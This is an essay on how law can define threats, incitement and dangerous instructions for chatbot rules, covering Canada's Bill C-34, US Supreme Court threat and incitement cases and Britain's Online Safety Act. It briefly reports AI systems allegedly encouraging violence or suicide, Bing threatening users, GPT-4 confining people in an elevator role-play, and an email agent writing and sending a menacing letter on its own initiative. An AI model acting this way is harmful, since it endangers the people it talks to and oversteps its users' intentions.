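# Defining dangerous speech in law precisely enough for AI safety rules

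## What a rule on dangerous speech has to settle

Democracies let people say many alarming and hateful things and punish only a few kinds of speech, among them threats to hurt someone and calls to commit violence. Until recently, a person did the speaking, and a judge or jury decided afterwards, from the evidence, whether the words were unlawful. Chatbots disrupt both parts of this arrangement by producing text that no person wrote and by receiving private messages in which some users talk about killing people. Legislatures have begun to write rules in response, and those rules need definitions of terms such as "threat", "harmful content" and "incites violence".

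California's governor signed a law in October 2025 that requires chatbot operators to keep a protocol for preventing suicidal content, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June, is far more detailed. It would place duties on the operators of large social media services and chatbots, and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to enforce them. The bill is not yet law, and its wording may still change. As of 5 December, a Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The responsible minister, Marc Miller, has defended the bill partly by pointing to the massacre at Tumbler Ridge,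 British Columbia.

### Three jobs for a definition

A definition of dangerous speech in an AI rule can determine what the state may punish a person for saying, what an AI service must not produce, or when a company must act on something a user has written. The same words can be treated differently under each use. An example is this invented message to a chatbot: "I'm going to kill my brother when he gets home tonight. Write me a note to tape to his door."

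Section 264.1 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2019) makes uttering threats an offence, with up to five years in prison if the threat is of death or bodily harm. Lawyers read such an offence as a list of elements, the separate facts that must all be shown before the definition is met. Here the elements are that the accused acted knowingly; that they uttered or conveyed something, or caused someone to receive it; that it was a threat; and that the threat was to kill or injure a person. A courier who delivers a sealed letter without knowing it contains threats has conveyed them, but has not committed the offence because the knowledge element is missing.

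The invented message has most of what a prosecutor needs, but no human being has received it. On the bare wording, it is at least arguable whether typing to software amounts to "uttering", and a court would also want to know what the user meant by the message. The American test for a "true threat" also depends partly on the speaker's state of mind. If the user prints the note and tapes it to the door, this becomes an ordinary threat case.

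Section 49 of the bill requires a chatbot's operator to take adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content to a user. One of the seven categories of harmful content is "content that incites violence", which must actively encourage or actively threaten violence and, in its context, be capable of leading somebody to do something that could, for instance, cause serious injury. This test applies to the chatbot's reply, and the user's sentence matters only as context. A chatbot that declines to write the note has produced nothing harmful. If it composes a vivid death threat, it has probably met the first requirement, though lawyers could argue about the second. Even then, one bad reply does not put the operator in breach, because the duty is to take adequate measures and a single failure is only evidence of whether they were adequate.

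Section 51 deals with what the user writes. If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious bodily harm, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The invented message meets that wording on its face, regardless of how the chatbot would have replied or whether a prosecutor would take the case.

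The bill uses different wording for the further step of telling the police. The Commission must issue guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and the trigger is reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone *will* commit an act that *would* cause death or serious harm to another person. The previous step uses "could" instead of "would". The message includes no name, address or mention of a weapon, so two sensible people might disagree about whether it meets the test for notifying the police. Legal experts told The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) that in the United States, technology companies generally may not give private conversations to third parties without a judge's permission, except in extreme circumstances such as an emergency that threatens death or serious physical injury.

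In real cases too, speech can be enough for police to act on but not enough for a charge. Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg* reports that a French police tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man at his home in April 2026 after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had passed the exchange to the French authorities. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors later dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions.

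A Florida case had the opposite result. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) records that OpenAI's automated system detected a man's plans to murder his ex-girlfriend and that a report went to the FBI. But he had also been texting her anonymously. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that his charges of stalking and making electronic threats rested on those texts as well as his messages to ChatGPT, and that police said the chats made the threats more credible.

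The dispute in Ottawa over how Bill C-34 should define hateful content reflects a disagreement about what the definition is for. The bill draws on a civil-law standard, and the Conservatives want the tougher wording of the criminal law, "intense and extreme". MediaPolicy.ca says the government's obvious answer is that the bill sends nobody to jail and does not require platforms to remove hate speech. That is a fair answer about punishment, but a weaker one about how companies will respond. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) puts the penalty for a violation at up to $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and a company facing that sum has reason to read the definition broadly and suppress whatever comes near it. A definition with no prison term attached can be somewhat looser, but how much looser depends on how companies apply it.

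### A working vocabulary

Some rules leave little to judgement. For many years US aviation rules barred anyone from piloting a commercial flight after a sixtieth birthday, and Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 law review article, used that rule to explain the choice facing anyone who drafts. The age limit is a bright-line rule: its content is fixed in advance, and applying it takes a calendar. The alternative Diver imagined, a ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident", is an open standard. Someone has to decide, pilot by pilot, what is unreasonable. (A technical standard is another thing altogether, a published specification of tests or methods.)

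Bill C-34 uses both bright lines, such as defining a "child" as anyone under 18, and open standards, such as requiring "adequate" measures. For social media services, the bill lists factors the Commission must weigh in judging adequacy, including the size of the service and the operator's technical and financial capacity. The matching section for chatbots has no such list. Diver would not have thought this a great loss, because he thought a list of factors adds little clarity while the meaning and weight of each one remain open.

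An open standard can be so vague that it is legally defective, and American courts have struck down laws on this ground. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the American vagueness doctrine as requiring legal rules to be clear enough to guide behaviour and prevent arbitrary enforcement. A law against "troubling" chatbot output would fail both requirements, because engineers could not tell what to build and officials could target whichever company they disliked.

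Overbreadth is a different fault from vagueness, and even a perfectly clear law can have it. A statute that forbade chatbots to output the word "kill" would be impossible to misunderstand, but it would outlaw help with crime novels, history homework and weedkiller. In US law, a statute is overbroad when it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech. In Canada, overbreadth falls under the constitutional right to liberty. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's rights review of the bill, describes an overbroad law as one that goes too far by covering some conduct unrelated to the law's purpose. Vagueness and overbreadth often occur together, but fixing one can cause the other. Replacing "troubling" with a list of forbidden words would remove the vagueness, but it would also ban uses of those words that the law was not meant to cover.

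A classifier is software that sorts text into categories. It might give the message about the brother a score of 0.91 for "threat". If the company has set a cut-off of 0.80, any score above that triggers a response, such as a refusal or a review by an employee. Even if the statute contains a carefully drafted definition, the company screens the user's message with the classifier and the cut-off.

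### When software applies the definition

The first difference from a court is volume. If a chatbot receives ten million messages a day and a classifier gets one in a thousand wrong, the classifier makes ten thousand mistakes a day, more than any appeal court could review. Each mistake either lets a dangerous message through or treats an innocent user as a danger.

Users also have no chance to make their case before the software decides. The bill provides something like a hearing only on social media, when an operator takes down material that sexually victimizes a child or intimate images shared without consent. The people involved may then make their case and ask for a second decision. Chatbot users, by contrast, can flag harmful output or a failure to respond to a crisis, and the operator must acknowledge the flag. If the software cuts off a conversation by mistake, the user can complain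 to the company's contact person or write to the Commission, but has no right to have the decision reviewed.

Several of the bill's definitions also depend on "the context in which it is communicated", and a classifier has only the context that the user typed. The Florida police used what the FBI forwarded to identify the ex-girlfriend and learn about the anonymous texts, one of which read "Cant wait to smell you". A chat log might not have shown either of these things.

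An AI model can also interpret the same rule in different ways. He and colleagues give the example of "minimize harm", which a model may apply only to physical injury or also to hurt feelings and damaged reputations, switching between the two unpredictably. They also describe an older model, GPT-4, playing an elevator operator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. Told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. When told that time had passed, it released them, on the reasoning that confinement was now doing more harm than good. Courts also disagree about rules, but appeals and binding precedent help resolve their disagreements. He and colleagues found nothing comparable in the methods companies use to train models on written principles.

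The hardest change concerns the chatbot's own output. Criminal liability for threats and incitement depends on the speaker's state of mind, and a chatbot's output has no speaker whose mind a court could examine. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing the company Character.AI, told Bloomberg Government that generative AI is "unhooked to human intervention" and that its output conveys no person's thoughts. The law professor Mary Anne Franks said that calling the output speech would not settle much, since incitement and threats are also speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims against Character.AI go ahead and declined to rule on whether the output was speech.

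Relying on the company's intent instead does little to help a prosecutor. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson argued that chatbot output probably has First Amendment protection, partly because users have a right to receive it. He also argued that if terrorists used a model to recruit, it would be hard to prove that its maker knew. Prosecutors are still trying, and NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reported one such attempt in April. The same report covers a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot pushed a man towards a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence and that the chatbot had referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. A court can at least examine that defence, because it concerns design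 and safeguards.

Bill C-34 mostly takes this route. Its definition of content that incites violence has no element of intent, and section 53, which lists behaviour that operators must guard against, includes simply "encouraging" acts that could cause death or serious harm. But the drafters were not consistent. Content used to bully a child counts only if it is reasonable to suspect that it "is communicated for the purpose of threatening, intimidating or humiliating the child". That definition, like the others, applies to chatbots, but the bill does not say how to determine a chatbot's purpose.

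### Four meanings of "precise"

People who ask for a precise definition of dangerous speech may want any of four things. They may want it to be clear, so that readers know what it covers. They may want it to be applied consistently, so that ten people judging the same hundred messages reach the same answers. They may want it to be measurable, so that a test can produce a result, such as the share of scripted threats after which a chatbot ends the conversation. Or they may want it to match the harm, so that it covers the messages that lead to violence and no others. The later sections test definitions on all four.

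Diver split precision a little differently, into transparency (words with well-defined and accepted meanings), accessibility (ease of application) and congruence (fit with the policy's aim). He proposed measuring them by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the rule's intended readers. How often the readers agreed with one another would measure transparency, how often they agreed with the rulemaker would measure congruence, and how long they took would measure accessibility. He warned that these measures would be "at best only expensive proxies".

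The experiment is a good one, but it doesn't distinguish clarity from agreement, and a rule can have one without the other. In Diver's own example, if everyone in aviation had come to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", they would all apply the rule alike, but an outsider reading it wouldn't know what it meant. A phrase like "serious threat" seems clear to everybody until they compare answers and find that they disagree.

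Diver's pilot rules translate easily to chatbots. A law could require a chatbot to end the conversation whenever a message contains "kill", "shoot" or "stab". That rule is clear, easy to test, and would be applied the same way by everyone. But it would also cut off a user who writes that a deadline will kill him, and miss one who writes that his brother won't see tomorrow. A rule to end the conversation when a message is "dangerous" comes closer to the harm but loses most of the clarity, consistency and ease of testing. Diver's third model was a set of tables covering every relevant combination of facts, which for chatbots might include a named target, a time, a weapon and a history of violence. He thought such a rule might sort cases accurately but would be hard to apply. Software can process long tables quickly, so that objection is now somewhat weaker. Getting the facts is still a problem,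 because the user may never mention whether there is a gun in the house.

Section 51 of the bill lies somewhere in between. The phrase "an intention to commit an act that could cause death" is easy to understand, but readers will disagree about whether it covers a novelist who pastes in a line of dialogue, or an employee who writes that he could strangle his boss. An operator can test its chatbot with scripted messages once somebody has decided the right answer for each. The wording would be alarming as the definition of a crime, but the section calls for an interruption and a referral, so a novelist flagged by mistake loses a few minutes and is irritated.

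## The elements of threats, incitement and dangerous instructions

American courts have spent more than fifty years separating threats and incitement from speech that only sounds alarming, and legislators who need a definition usually borrow from them. It helps to know why an element exists before copying it. Judges added several to keep people out of prison for jokes and political rants, and those elements give odd results when applied to words produced by a chatbot.

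### Four cases about threats

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 1917 statute against knowingly and wilfully threatening the president, but held that prosecutors must first prove a true threat and that political hyperbole isn't one. The defendant was an 18-year-old who told a small discussion group at a rally by the Washington Monument in August 1966 that he had to report for his army physical and wasn't going. If they ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L. B. J." An army investigator heard him, and a jury convicted him. The Court reversed the conviction based on the setting, the listeners' laughter and the fact that the threat depended on his being inducted, which he had vowed would never happen. It did not settle what "wilfully" required of the speaker's state of mind.

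Justice Douglas gave an example of a court ignoring context. A fifteenth-century innkeeper, whose inn was called the Crown, told his son that he would be heir to the Crown if he behaved. The authorities reportedly hanged, drew and quartered the innkeeper for imagining the death of the king. A keyword filter would also have flagged his remark, because it matches words without considering their context.

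The U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia v. Black* (2003) concerned two cross-burning incidents. Barry Black led a Ku Klux Klan rally in a private field, with the owner's permission, where a cross was burned at least 300 yards from the road. Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara tried to burn a cross in the yard of Elliott's neighbour James Jubilee, an African American who had asked about gunfire from behind the Elliott house. Virginia law made it a felony to burn a cross with intent to intimidate and let juries infer that intent from the burning alone. The Court upheld the ban, but four justices found the inference unconstitutional as Virginia's judges had explained it to juries, because it treated burning a cross at a rally the same as burning one in a neighbour's yard. Black's conviction did not stand.

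*Black* also supplied the definition that most later courts quote. A true threat is a statement "where the speaker means to communicate a serious expression of an intent" to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry out the threat, because the law protects people from the fear of violence as well as from the violence itself. The phrase "means to communicate" is ambiguous. It could be read to require that the speaker intend to threaten, or only that he intend to say the words, and lower courts divided over the point for the next twenty years.

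*Elonis v. United States* (2015) gave the U.S. Supreme Court a chance to settle what state of mind a conviction for making threats requires. After his wife left him in 2010, Anthony Elonis posted violent rap lyrics on Facebook under the name "Tone Dougie", mixed with disclaimers that they were fictitious. One post adapted a comedy sketch about what it is illegal to say, and described the best spot from which to fire a mortar at his wife's house. She obtained a protection order. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would see a threat. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The federal statute did not specify a state of mind, but courts presume that a crime requires a guilty one, so negligence was not enough. It would be enough that the speaker intended to threaten or knew that readers would see a threat. The Court declined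 to decide whether a less culpable state of mind could also be enough, or whether the First Amendment requires a particular state of mind.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Kagan, that the First Amendment requires proof that a speaker had some awareness that his words were threatening, and that recklessness is enough. Over two years, Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some were banal, but others suggested that he was watching her, and one read, "You're not being good for human relations. Die." She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, without having to show that he realised it.

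### The two-part test

The American definition of a threat now has an objective element and a subjective element. Prosecutors must show that the statement, taken in context, conveys a real possibility that the speaker will commit unlawful violence. They must also show that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view it as threatening violence.

For the objective half, Colorado's courts have juries consider five factors, which Justice Barrett quoted in *Counterman*: the statement's part in a wider exchange, the platform and its conventions, the manner of delivery (anonymous or signed, private or public), the relationship between the speaker and the recipient, and the recipient's reaction. A company screening chats would have evidence on at most the first three.

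The invented message from the previous section illustrates the subjective half. Suppose the user has taped his note to his brother's door. If he wants his brother to take it as a threat, he acts with purpose. If he is practically certain that his brother will, he acts with knowledge. If he realises that his brother may well take it that way and tapes it up regardless, he is reckless. If this never occurs to him, though it would have occurred to a reasonable person, he is negligent. *Counterman* requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. He must also know what the note says, unlike the courier with the sealed letter.

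Kagan protected the negligent speaker mainly to keep other people from censoring themselves. She accepted that a threat frightens its target whatever its author was thinking. But people who are unsure where the legal line falls, fear that a court will misjudge them, or can't afford a lawyer will avoid saying lawful things that might come near it. Requiring proof of a guilty mind reduces that self-censorship, though it lets some real threats go unpunished. She stopped at recklessness because each stricter requirement would free more culpable people while presumably adding less and less protection for lawful speech.

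Justice Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a bar for threats generally but enough for stalking, where the repetition removes most of the doubt. She argued from history and *Black* that threatening is something one does on purpose. She also warned that, because norms of speech vary between online communities, a teenager could face prison under a recklessness test for sending violent lyrics to a classmate. Her best example was Charles Evers, who told a crowd during a civil rights boycott that if they caught anyone going into racist stores, "we're gonna break your damn neck." In 1982 the Court held that his speeches were protected because he lacked the intent that incitement requires. Sotomayor said he would have lost under a recklessness test for threats, because he must have known that someone might feel threatened. The majority answered in general terms that speech bordering on threats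 is less central to the First Amendment than speech bordering on incitement, and did not explain how Evers's case would now come out.

Justice Barrett, by contrast, argued for an objective standard. True threats are unprotected because of the harm they do, and that harm is the same whether or not the speaker is aware of it. States may already restrict false advertising and the defamation of private people on an objective standard, so she thought the decision left ordinary Americans better protected against lies than against threats to their lives. She also thought the definition of a true threat was already narrow and that context would exclude jokes. In her view, a subjective element mostly helps speakers who are too deluded to see that their words are threatening, who deviously write a disclaimer first, or who are lucky enough to leave no evidence of their state of mind. She called the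 choice of recklessness "a Goldilocks judgment", and Kagan accepted the label while defending the middle standard.

Both dissatisfied justices made points that drafters can use. Sotomayor suggested borrowing a stricter form of recklessness from defamation law, under which the speaker must have had a high degree of awareness that the statement was probably threatening. A legislature could write that standard into a statute, since the Constitution sets only a minimum. Barrett pointed out that the new rule applies well beyond prison sentences, to restraining orders, civil penalties and school discipline. A state therefore can't avoid the mental element by punishing threats with a fine instead of jail.

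### Incitement

A speaker makes a threat by telling the target that he means to do violence, and commits incitement by urging someone else to do it. The governing test for incitement comes from a case about another Klan rally. The National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* recounts that Clarence Brandenburg told a crowd of hooded figures that "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law and held that a state may forbid advocacy of violence only when it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

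Speech that fails any of the three requirements is protected. The intent requirement protects novelists, historians and theorists of revolution, along with careless speakers whose audience happens to riot. The imminence requirement protects talk about some later day. In *Hess v. Indiana*, decided four years after *Brandenburg*, police were clearing an antiwar demonstration from a street when a protester said that the crowd would take the street "later", and the Court found that too indefinite to punish. The likelihood requirement protects speakers whom nobody is likely to follow.

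Incitement requires a higher level of intent than threats do. In *Counterman* the Court described that level as presumably equal to purpose or knowledge, and gave a historical reason for the difference. Incitement is close to political protest, and earlier courts had let governments imprison people for opposing a war or belonging to a disfavored party. Sotomayor found the distinction weak, because a call for violence usually frightens the people it is aimed at. A prosecutor who can't prove intent to incite could charge the same speech as a threat.

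The *Brandenburg* test was made for a speaker addressing a crowd. A chatbot that spends three weeks agreeing with a lonely user's grievances, and eventually suggests a date next month for acting on them, may be more dangerous than such a speaker. It still would not meet the test for incitement, because no one intended the crime and next month is hardly imminent. A prosecutor might prove likelihood, perhaps easily, but not intent or imminence. A legislature that wants to reach such conversations therefore has to drop or replace those two requirements, as Canada's Bill C-34 does with intent in its definition of content that incites violence.

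### Instructions for committing a crime

A manual is neither a threat nor a call to violence, and a reader may not act on it for months. The case drafters cite is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1997. The European Audiovisual Observatory recounts that Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's ex-wife and disabled eight-year-old son so that Horn would receive $2 million from the boy's injury settlement. Perry worked from the 130-page book *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher for aiding and abetting murder.

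According to Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that the book was meant to train professional murderers, and argued only that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The trial judge accepted this argument, but the appeals court rejected it. According to MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University), the appeals court distinguished the abstract teaching that violence is right or necessary, which is protected, from preparing people to commit violence, which is not.

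Without the concession, the relatives would have had to prove the publisher's purpose. The judges thought this possible because of the book's promotional description and a subject so narrow that the book was "effectively targeted exclusively to criminals" (passage reproduced in Frissell's 1997 mailing-list post, *Rice v Paladin Enterprises*). The point never reached a jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the publisher's insurer decided not to risk a trial, according to *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* from IBPA, a publishers' trade association. *Rice* therefore establishes that such a suit can go ahead, but not that the publisher was liable.

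Congress took a similar approach to bombs in 1999. Section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code covers teaching people to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do it. Either act is a crime only if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A mining engineer and a terrorist could hand out the same page and only the terrorist would be guilty, because guilt depends on what the person handing it over intends or knows.

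This design is attractive to drafters because it does not restrict chemistry textbooks. It is much less useful against a general-purpose chatbot, because the company that runs one does not want anything blown up, and its product, like a public library, is very different from *Hit Man*. But if a company tuned a model on weapons manuals and advertised it to criminals, a court could infer the company's purpose from the design and marketing, as the judges in *Rice* were prepared to do.

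Under the knowledge route, a company's liability may depend on whether an employee has read the conversation. A user who asks how to build a bomb may have explained two messages earlier what it is for. That explanation is on the company's servers, but if no employee has read it, it is doubtful that the company knows about it. Knowledge becomes much easier to argue once a reviewer opens the flagged chat and leaves the account running. This wording therefore gives companies an incentive not to look at their users' conversations, which legislators would not choose deliberately.

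### The British offence

Parliament rewrote the British law on threats for the internet, and section 181 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out the elements more plainly than any of the American cases. A person commits the offence by sending a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm, either intending that someone who encounters it will fear that the threat will be carried out, or being reckless as to whether they will. The maximum sentence is five years. The section came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in January 2024.

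Recklessness is thus the minimum in both Britain and America, though Parliament chose it and the Supreme Court imposed it. In the British offence, "serious harm" includes rape and serious financial loss as well as grievous bodily harm, with a defence for someone who uses a financial threat to back up a reasonable demand. The offence also covers threats of violence by somebody else, such as "my cousins will come for you", while the American definition refers to violence that the speaker means to commit. In Britain, the speaker must at least have been reckless about causing fear that the threat would be carried out. An American prosecutor has to show only that the speaker ignored a risk of being seen as threatening, which is slightly easier.

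Section 182 has several rules that matter for AI, though its drafters seem to have been thinking of forwarded posts. It makes no difference who created the content of a message. A person who causes a message to be sent counts as sending it, but the provider of an internet service "by means of which a communication is sent" does not. Higson-Bliss, a legal academic at Keele University, argues that the new offence won't solve many of the problems with the laws it replaced.

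Section 184 of the same Act makes it an offence to do something *capable* of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm, if the act was *intended* to do so. The harm need not happen, and the sender need not know who the other person is. An outsider can assess capability from the message itself, and the intent requirement excludes doctors and novelists who discuss self-harm without meaning to encourage or assist it.

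### Four hard cases

If a user posts that the finance minister "should be strung up" and a hundred people reply with laughing faces, a court applying *Watts* would easily acquit. Its reasons would all come from outside the sentence, namely the argument under way, the audience and the absence of any plan. Before *Watts*, judges who read only the sentence convicted people under the same statute. Douglas listed one such conviction, from the Second World War, for posters urging people to hang President Roosevelt. The British statute has no exception for political hyperbole, so to acquit, a court there would have to find that the post conveys no threat or that the poster never thought anyone would be afraid.

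Song lyrics are harder to judge because the genre is supposed to sound menacing. Elonis's disclaimers suggest that his posts weren't threats, but the detail about a mortar's line of sight to his wife's sun room suggests that they were. A reasonable listener who knows the couple's history will understand the posts differently from a stranger. Sotomayor warned that stereotypes also affect such judgements, citing research on how people perceive rap. The subjective half of the test offers musicians some protection, since a performer can honestly believe that an audience recognises the form. It offers the same protection to someone who puts a real threat into rhyme so that he can deny meaning it. A jury can consider the speaker's other conduct when deciding whether he was performing or making a threat.

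The third case is a threat made only to a chatbot, such as a user typing that he is going to kill his brother. A true threat need not reach its target. President Johnson wasn't at the Washington Monument to hear the statement in *Watts*, but other people were. The objective half of the *Counterman* test concerns what the statement conveys "to the person on the other end", and a chatbot is not a person. If an employee later reads the chat, that half may be satisfied. The subjective half would still be hard to prove, because a user who believed that no human would ever see his words can't easily have disregarded a risk of frightening one. A clear notice that staff review dangerous chats would weaken that defence. British law probably gives the same result, because it refers to fear in "an individual encountering the message", which excludes software.

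Prosecutors have already faced this difficulty. In Strasbourg they had only the chat, while in Florida they also had the man's texts to his ex-girlfriend.

The fourth case, in which the chatbot writes the note and the user tapes it to the door, is the easiest. The user knows what the note says and can see how his brother will take it, and the British Act expressly makes authorship irrelevant. No American test requires the speaker to have composed the words either, so the chatbot is in the same position as a book of model letters.

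Small changes to the facts make the case difficult again. Suppose a tenant asks for a firm letter to her landlord, the software produces one hinting that accidents happen to people who keep deposits, and she sends it unread. She is like a courier who delivers a sealed letter without knowing what it says. If she reads it and misses the hint, she is negligent at worst. Suppose instead that she gives an AI agent access to her email and tells it to get the deposit back, and it writes and sends the letter by itself. The landlord is just as frightened. In Britain she might count as having caused the message to be sent, but neither she nor anyone else intended to frighten the landlord or thought about whether the letter would.

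### What is left when no human speaks

The legal definitions of threats, incitement and dangerous instructions each combine elements about the words and their effects with elements about the speaker's state of mind. The emailing agent shows that only the elements about words and effects can be applied to a machine.

| Definition | Elements that AI output can satisfy | Elements that fail |
|---|---|---|
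| True threat (US) | Words that a reasonable reader would take as a serious threat of violence | Conscious disregard of the risk that others would see a threat |
| Incitement (US) | Likelihood of lawless action, and sometimes imminence | Intent to produce it |
| Bomb-making instructions (US, section 842(p)) | Teaching or distributing the information | Intent that it serve a violent crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one |
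| Threatening communications (UK, section 181) | A message conveying a threat of death or serious harm | A "person" who sends it, and that person's intention or recklessness |

Whether an AI system's words count as a threat may depend on whether the reader believes the system could act on them. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) cites a report from early 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was threatening its users. Most people would doubt that a search engine could hurt them, so the reasonable reader might see no real possibility of violence. The same words would be more alarming from an agent that has the user's address and a credit card.

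The legal tests for state of mind require more than a line that reads like intent, which a prosecutor could find in the long chains of reasoning that modern AI systems produce before they answer. Recklessness, for example, is blameworthy because a person notices a danger to someone else and decides to go ahead. Henderson and colleagues state that AI doesn't act consciously or with purpose, and they treat its output as the product of the training data, the developers' choices and some randomness. Someone who believes a model is conscious would still have to explain what punishing it would accomplish.

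The disagreement between Barrett and Kagan applies differently when a language model writes the threat. Barrett argued that the harm of a threat doesn't depend on its author's thoughts, and a threat with no author is the clearest example. Kagan replied that an objective test frightens honest people into silence. A language model can't be frightened into silence, but a company worried about liability will train its model to refuse, so the crime novelist and the frightened tenant lose help that the law was never meant to deny them. The chilling effect then falls on users, who have no say in where the company draws its line.

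### Whose mind, or whose care

If a human must supply the missing element, the user is the obvious candidate. This works when the user is the wrongdoer, as with the note on the door, and it lets prosecutors use existing offences without amendment. It fails when the user is innocent, like the tenant with the agent, and it is absurd when the user is the victim. Henderson and colleagues mention a man who ended his life after a chatbot reportedly encouraged him to. A court could not determine from his intentions whether the company had done anything wrong.

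A court could also consider the developer's state of mind. Developers will rarely have a harmful purpose unless they make a product like *Hit Man*, and it is hard to prove that they knew about one particular conversation. Recklessness looks easier to prove. Companies "red-team" their models, trying to provoke harmful output before the public does, and they keep the results. A report showing that a model writes convincing death threats once in every two thousand attempts is good evidence that its developer was aware of the risk.

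But the test in *Counterman* is whether the speaker was aware of, and disregarded, a risk that his own communications would come across as threatening. Knowing that a few outputs among billions will be menacing is different, and closer to a car maker's knowledge that some drivers will crash. The risk must also be unjustifiable, so a court would have to weigh it against the product's benefits. A company that tests carefully also produces far more evidence that could be used against it than one that never tests. A drafter who takes this approach should at least stop a test report from counting against a company that acted on it.

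Section 186 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* makes a company's directors and managers liable for a threatening communication if it is attributable to their neglect. The mental element is still required, because this liability applies only once the company itself has committed the offence, and for that somebody must have had the guilty mind.

Under a duty of care, the law would ask whether the company took the precautions that a reasonable company would have taken, whether their absence caused harm, and who suffered it. Courts routinely decide such questions about ladders and medicines. They would consider evidence about filters, testing and response times instead of evidence about thoughts. A red-team report would now count in the company's favour rather than against it, because it shows that the company was looking for dangers.

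Henderson and colleagues take a similar but more limited position. They examined defamation, wrongful death and speech integral to a crime, and found many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model generates. One is Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. Whether it protects an AI company depends on how the system works. It is easier to argue that a system is passing on other people's words if it only quotes web pages than if it composes its own text. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want courts to examine how systems are engineered so that the law rewards investment in safety mechanisms.

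In the United States, a duty of care over output faces a serious constitutional problem, because it relies on negligence, a standard the Supreme Court ruled out for threats in *Counterman*. A fine for carelessly letting a model produce a threat may conflict with that ruling if chatbot output counts as the company's protected speech, but the ruling does not apply if the output counts as the behaviour of a product. The judge in the Character.AI case declined to decide which it is. A state defending such a law would probably quote a footnote in *Counterman* where Kagan set aside the cases on false advertising because commercial speech is less easily chilled. That argument has some force, since a chatbot company has lawyers, insurance and a strong financial reason to keep its product running. But the footnote was about advertisements, and helping someone write a protest speech is much closer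 to what the First Amendment protects most.

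## How clear and how narrow courts require a speech law to be

Courts can strike down a speech law for its wording even if the elements of its definition are sensible. American judges check the wording for vagueness and overbreadth. If the law singles out speech for its content, the government usually must also pass "strict scrutiny" by showing that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Canadian and European judges ask similar questions but accept looser wording.

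### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

American lawyers usually start with *Grayned v. City of Rockford*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972. About 200 people had demonstrated outside an Illinois high school over its treatment of Black students. Police arrested Richard Grayned under an ordinance that banned wilfully making noise next to a school in session if the noise "disturbs or tends to disturb" the school's peace or good order. Justice Marshall wrote that vague laws trap innocent people who had no fair warning, and that they leave police officers, judges and juries to make policy case by case, which invites discrimination. Vague speech laws also cause the self-censorship that later worried Justice Kagan in *Counterman*, so courts require speech laws to be clearer than other laws.

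Grayned still lost this argument. The ordinance applied only to wilful noise made beside a school while classes were running, and the Court expected Illinois judges to read "tends to disturb" as meaning actual or imminent disruption. Witnesses can describe whether a noise disrupted a lesson. Marshall wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language", which suggests that a legal definition of a threat need not be perfectly precise either.

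The Communications Decency Act of 1996 threatened people with up to two years in prison for knowingly sending "indecent" material to a minor online, or for displaying sexual material in "patently offensive" terms where minors could see it. Congress defined neither phrase, and the law wasn't limited to a setting that would narrow their meaning. When the Supreme Court struck down both bans in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), Justice Stevens asked whether a speaker could be confident that a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape was legal. Congress had taken "patently offensive" from the legal test for obscenity but left out the parts that limit it, such as the requirement that the law specify the sexual conduct it covers. The Court reasoned that the ambiguity increased the law's burden on speech, and found that Congress had not shown why a narrower law wouldn't do. It did not hold the terms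 void for vagueness.

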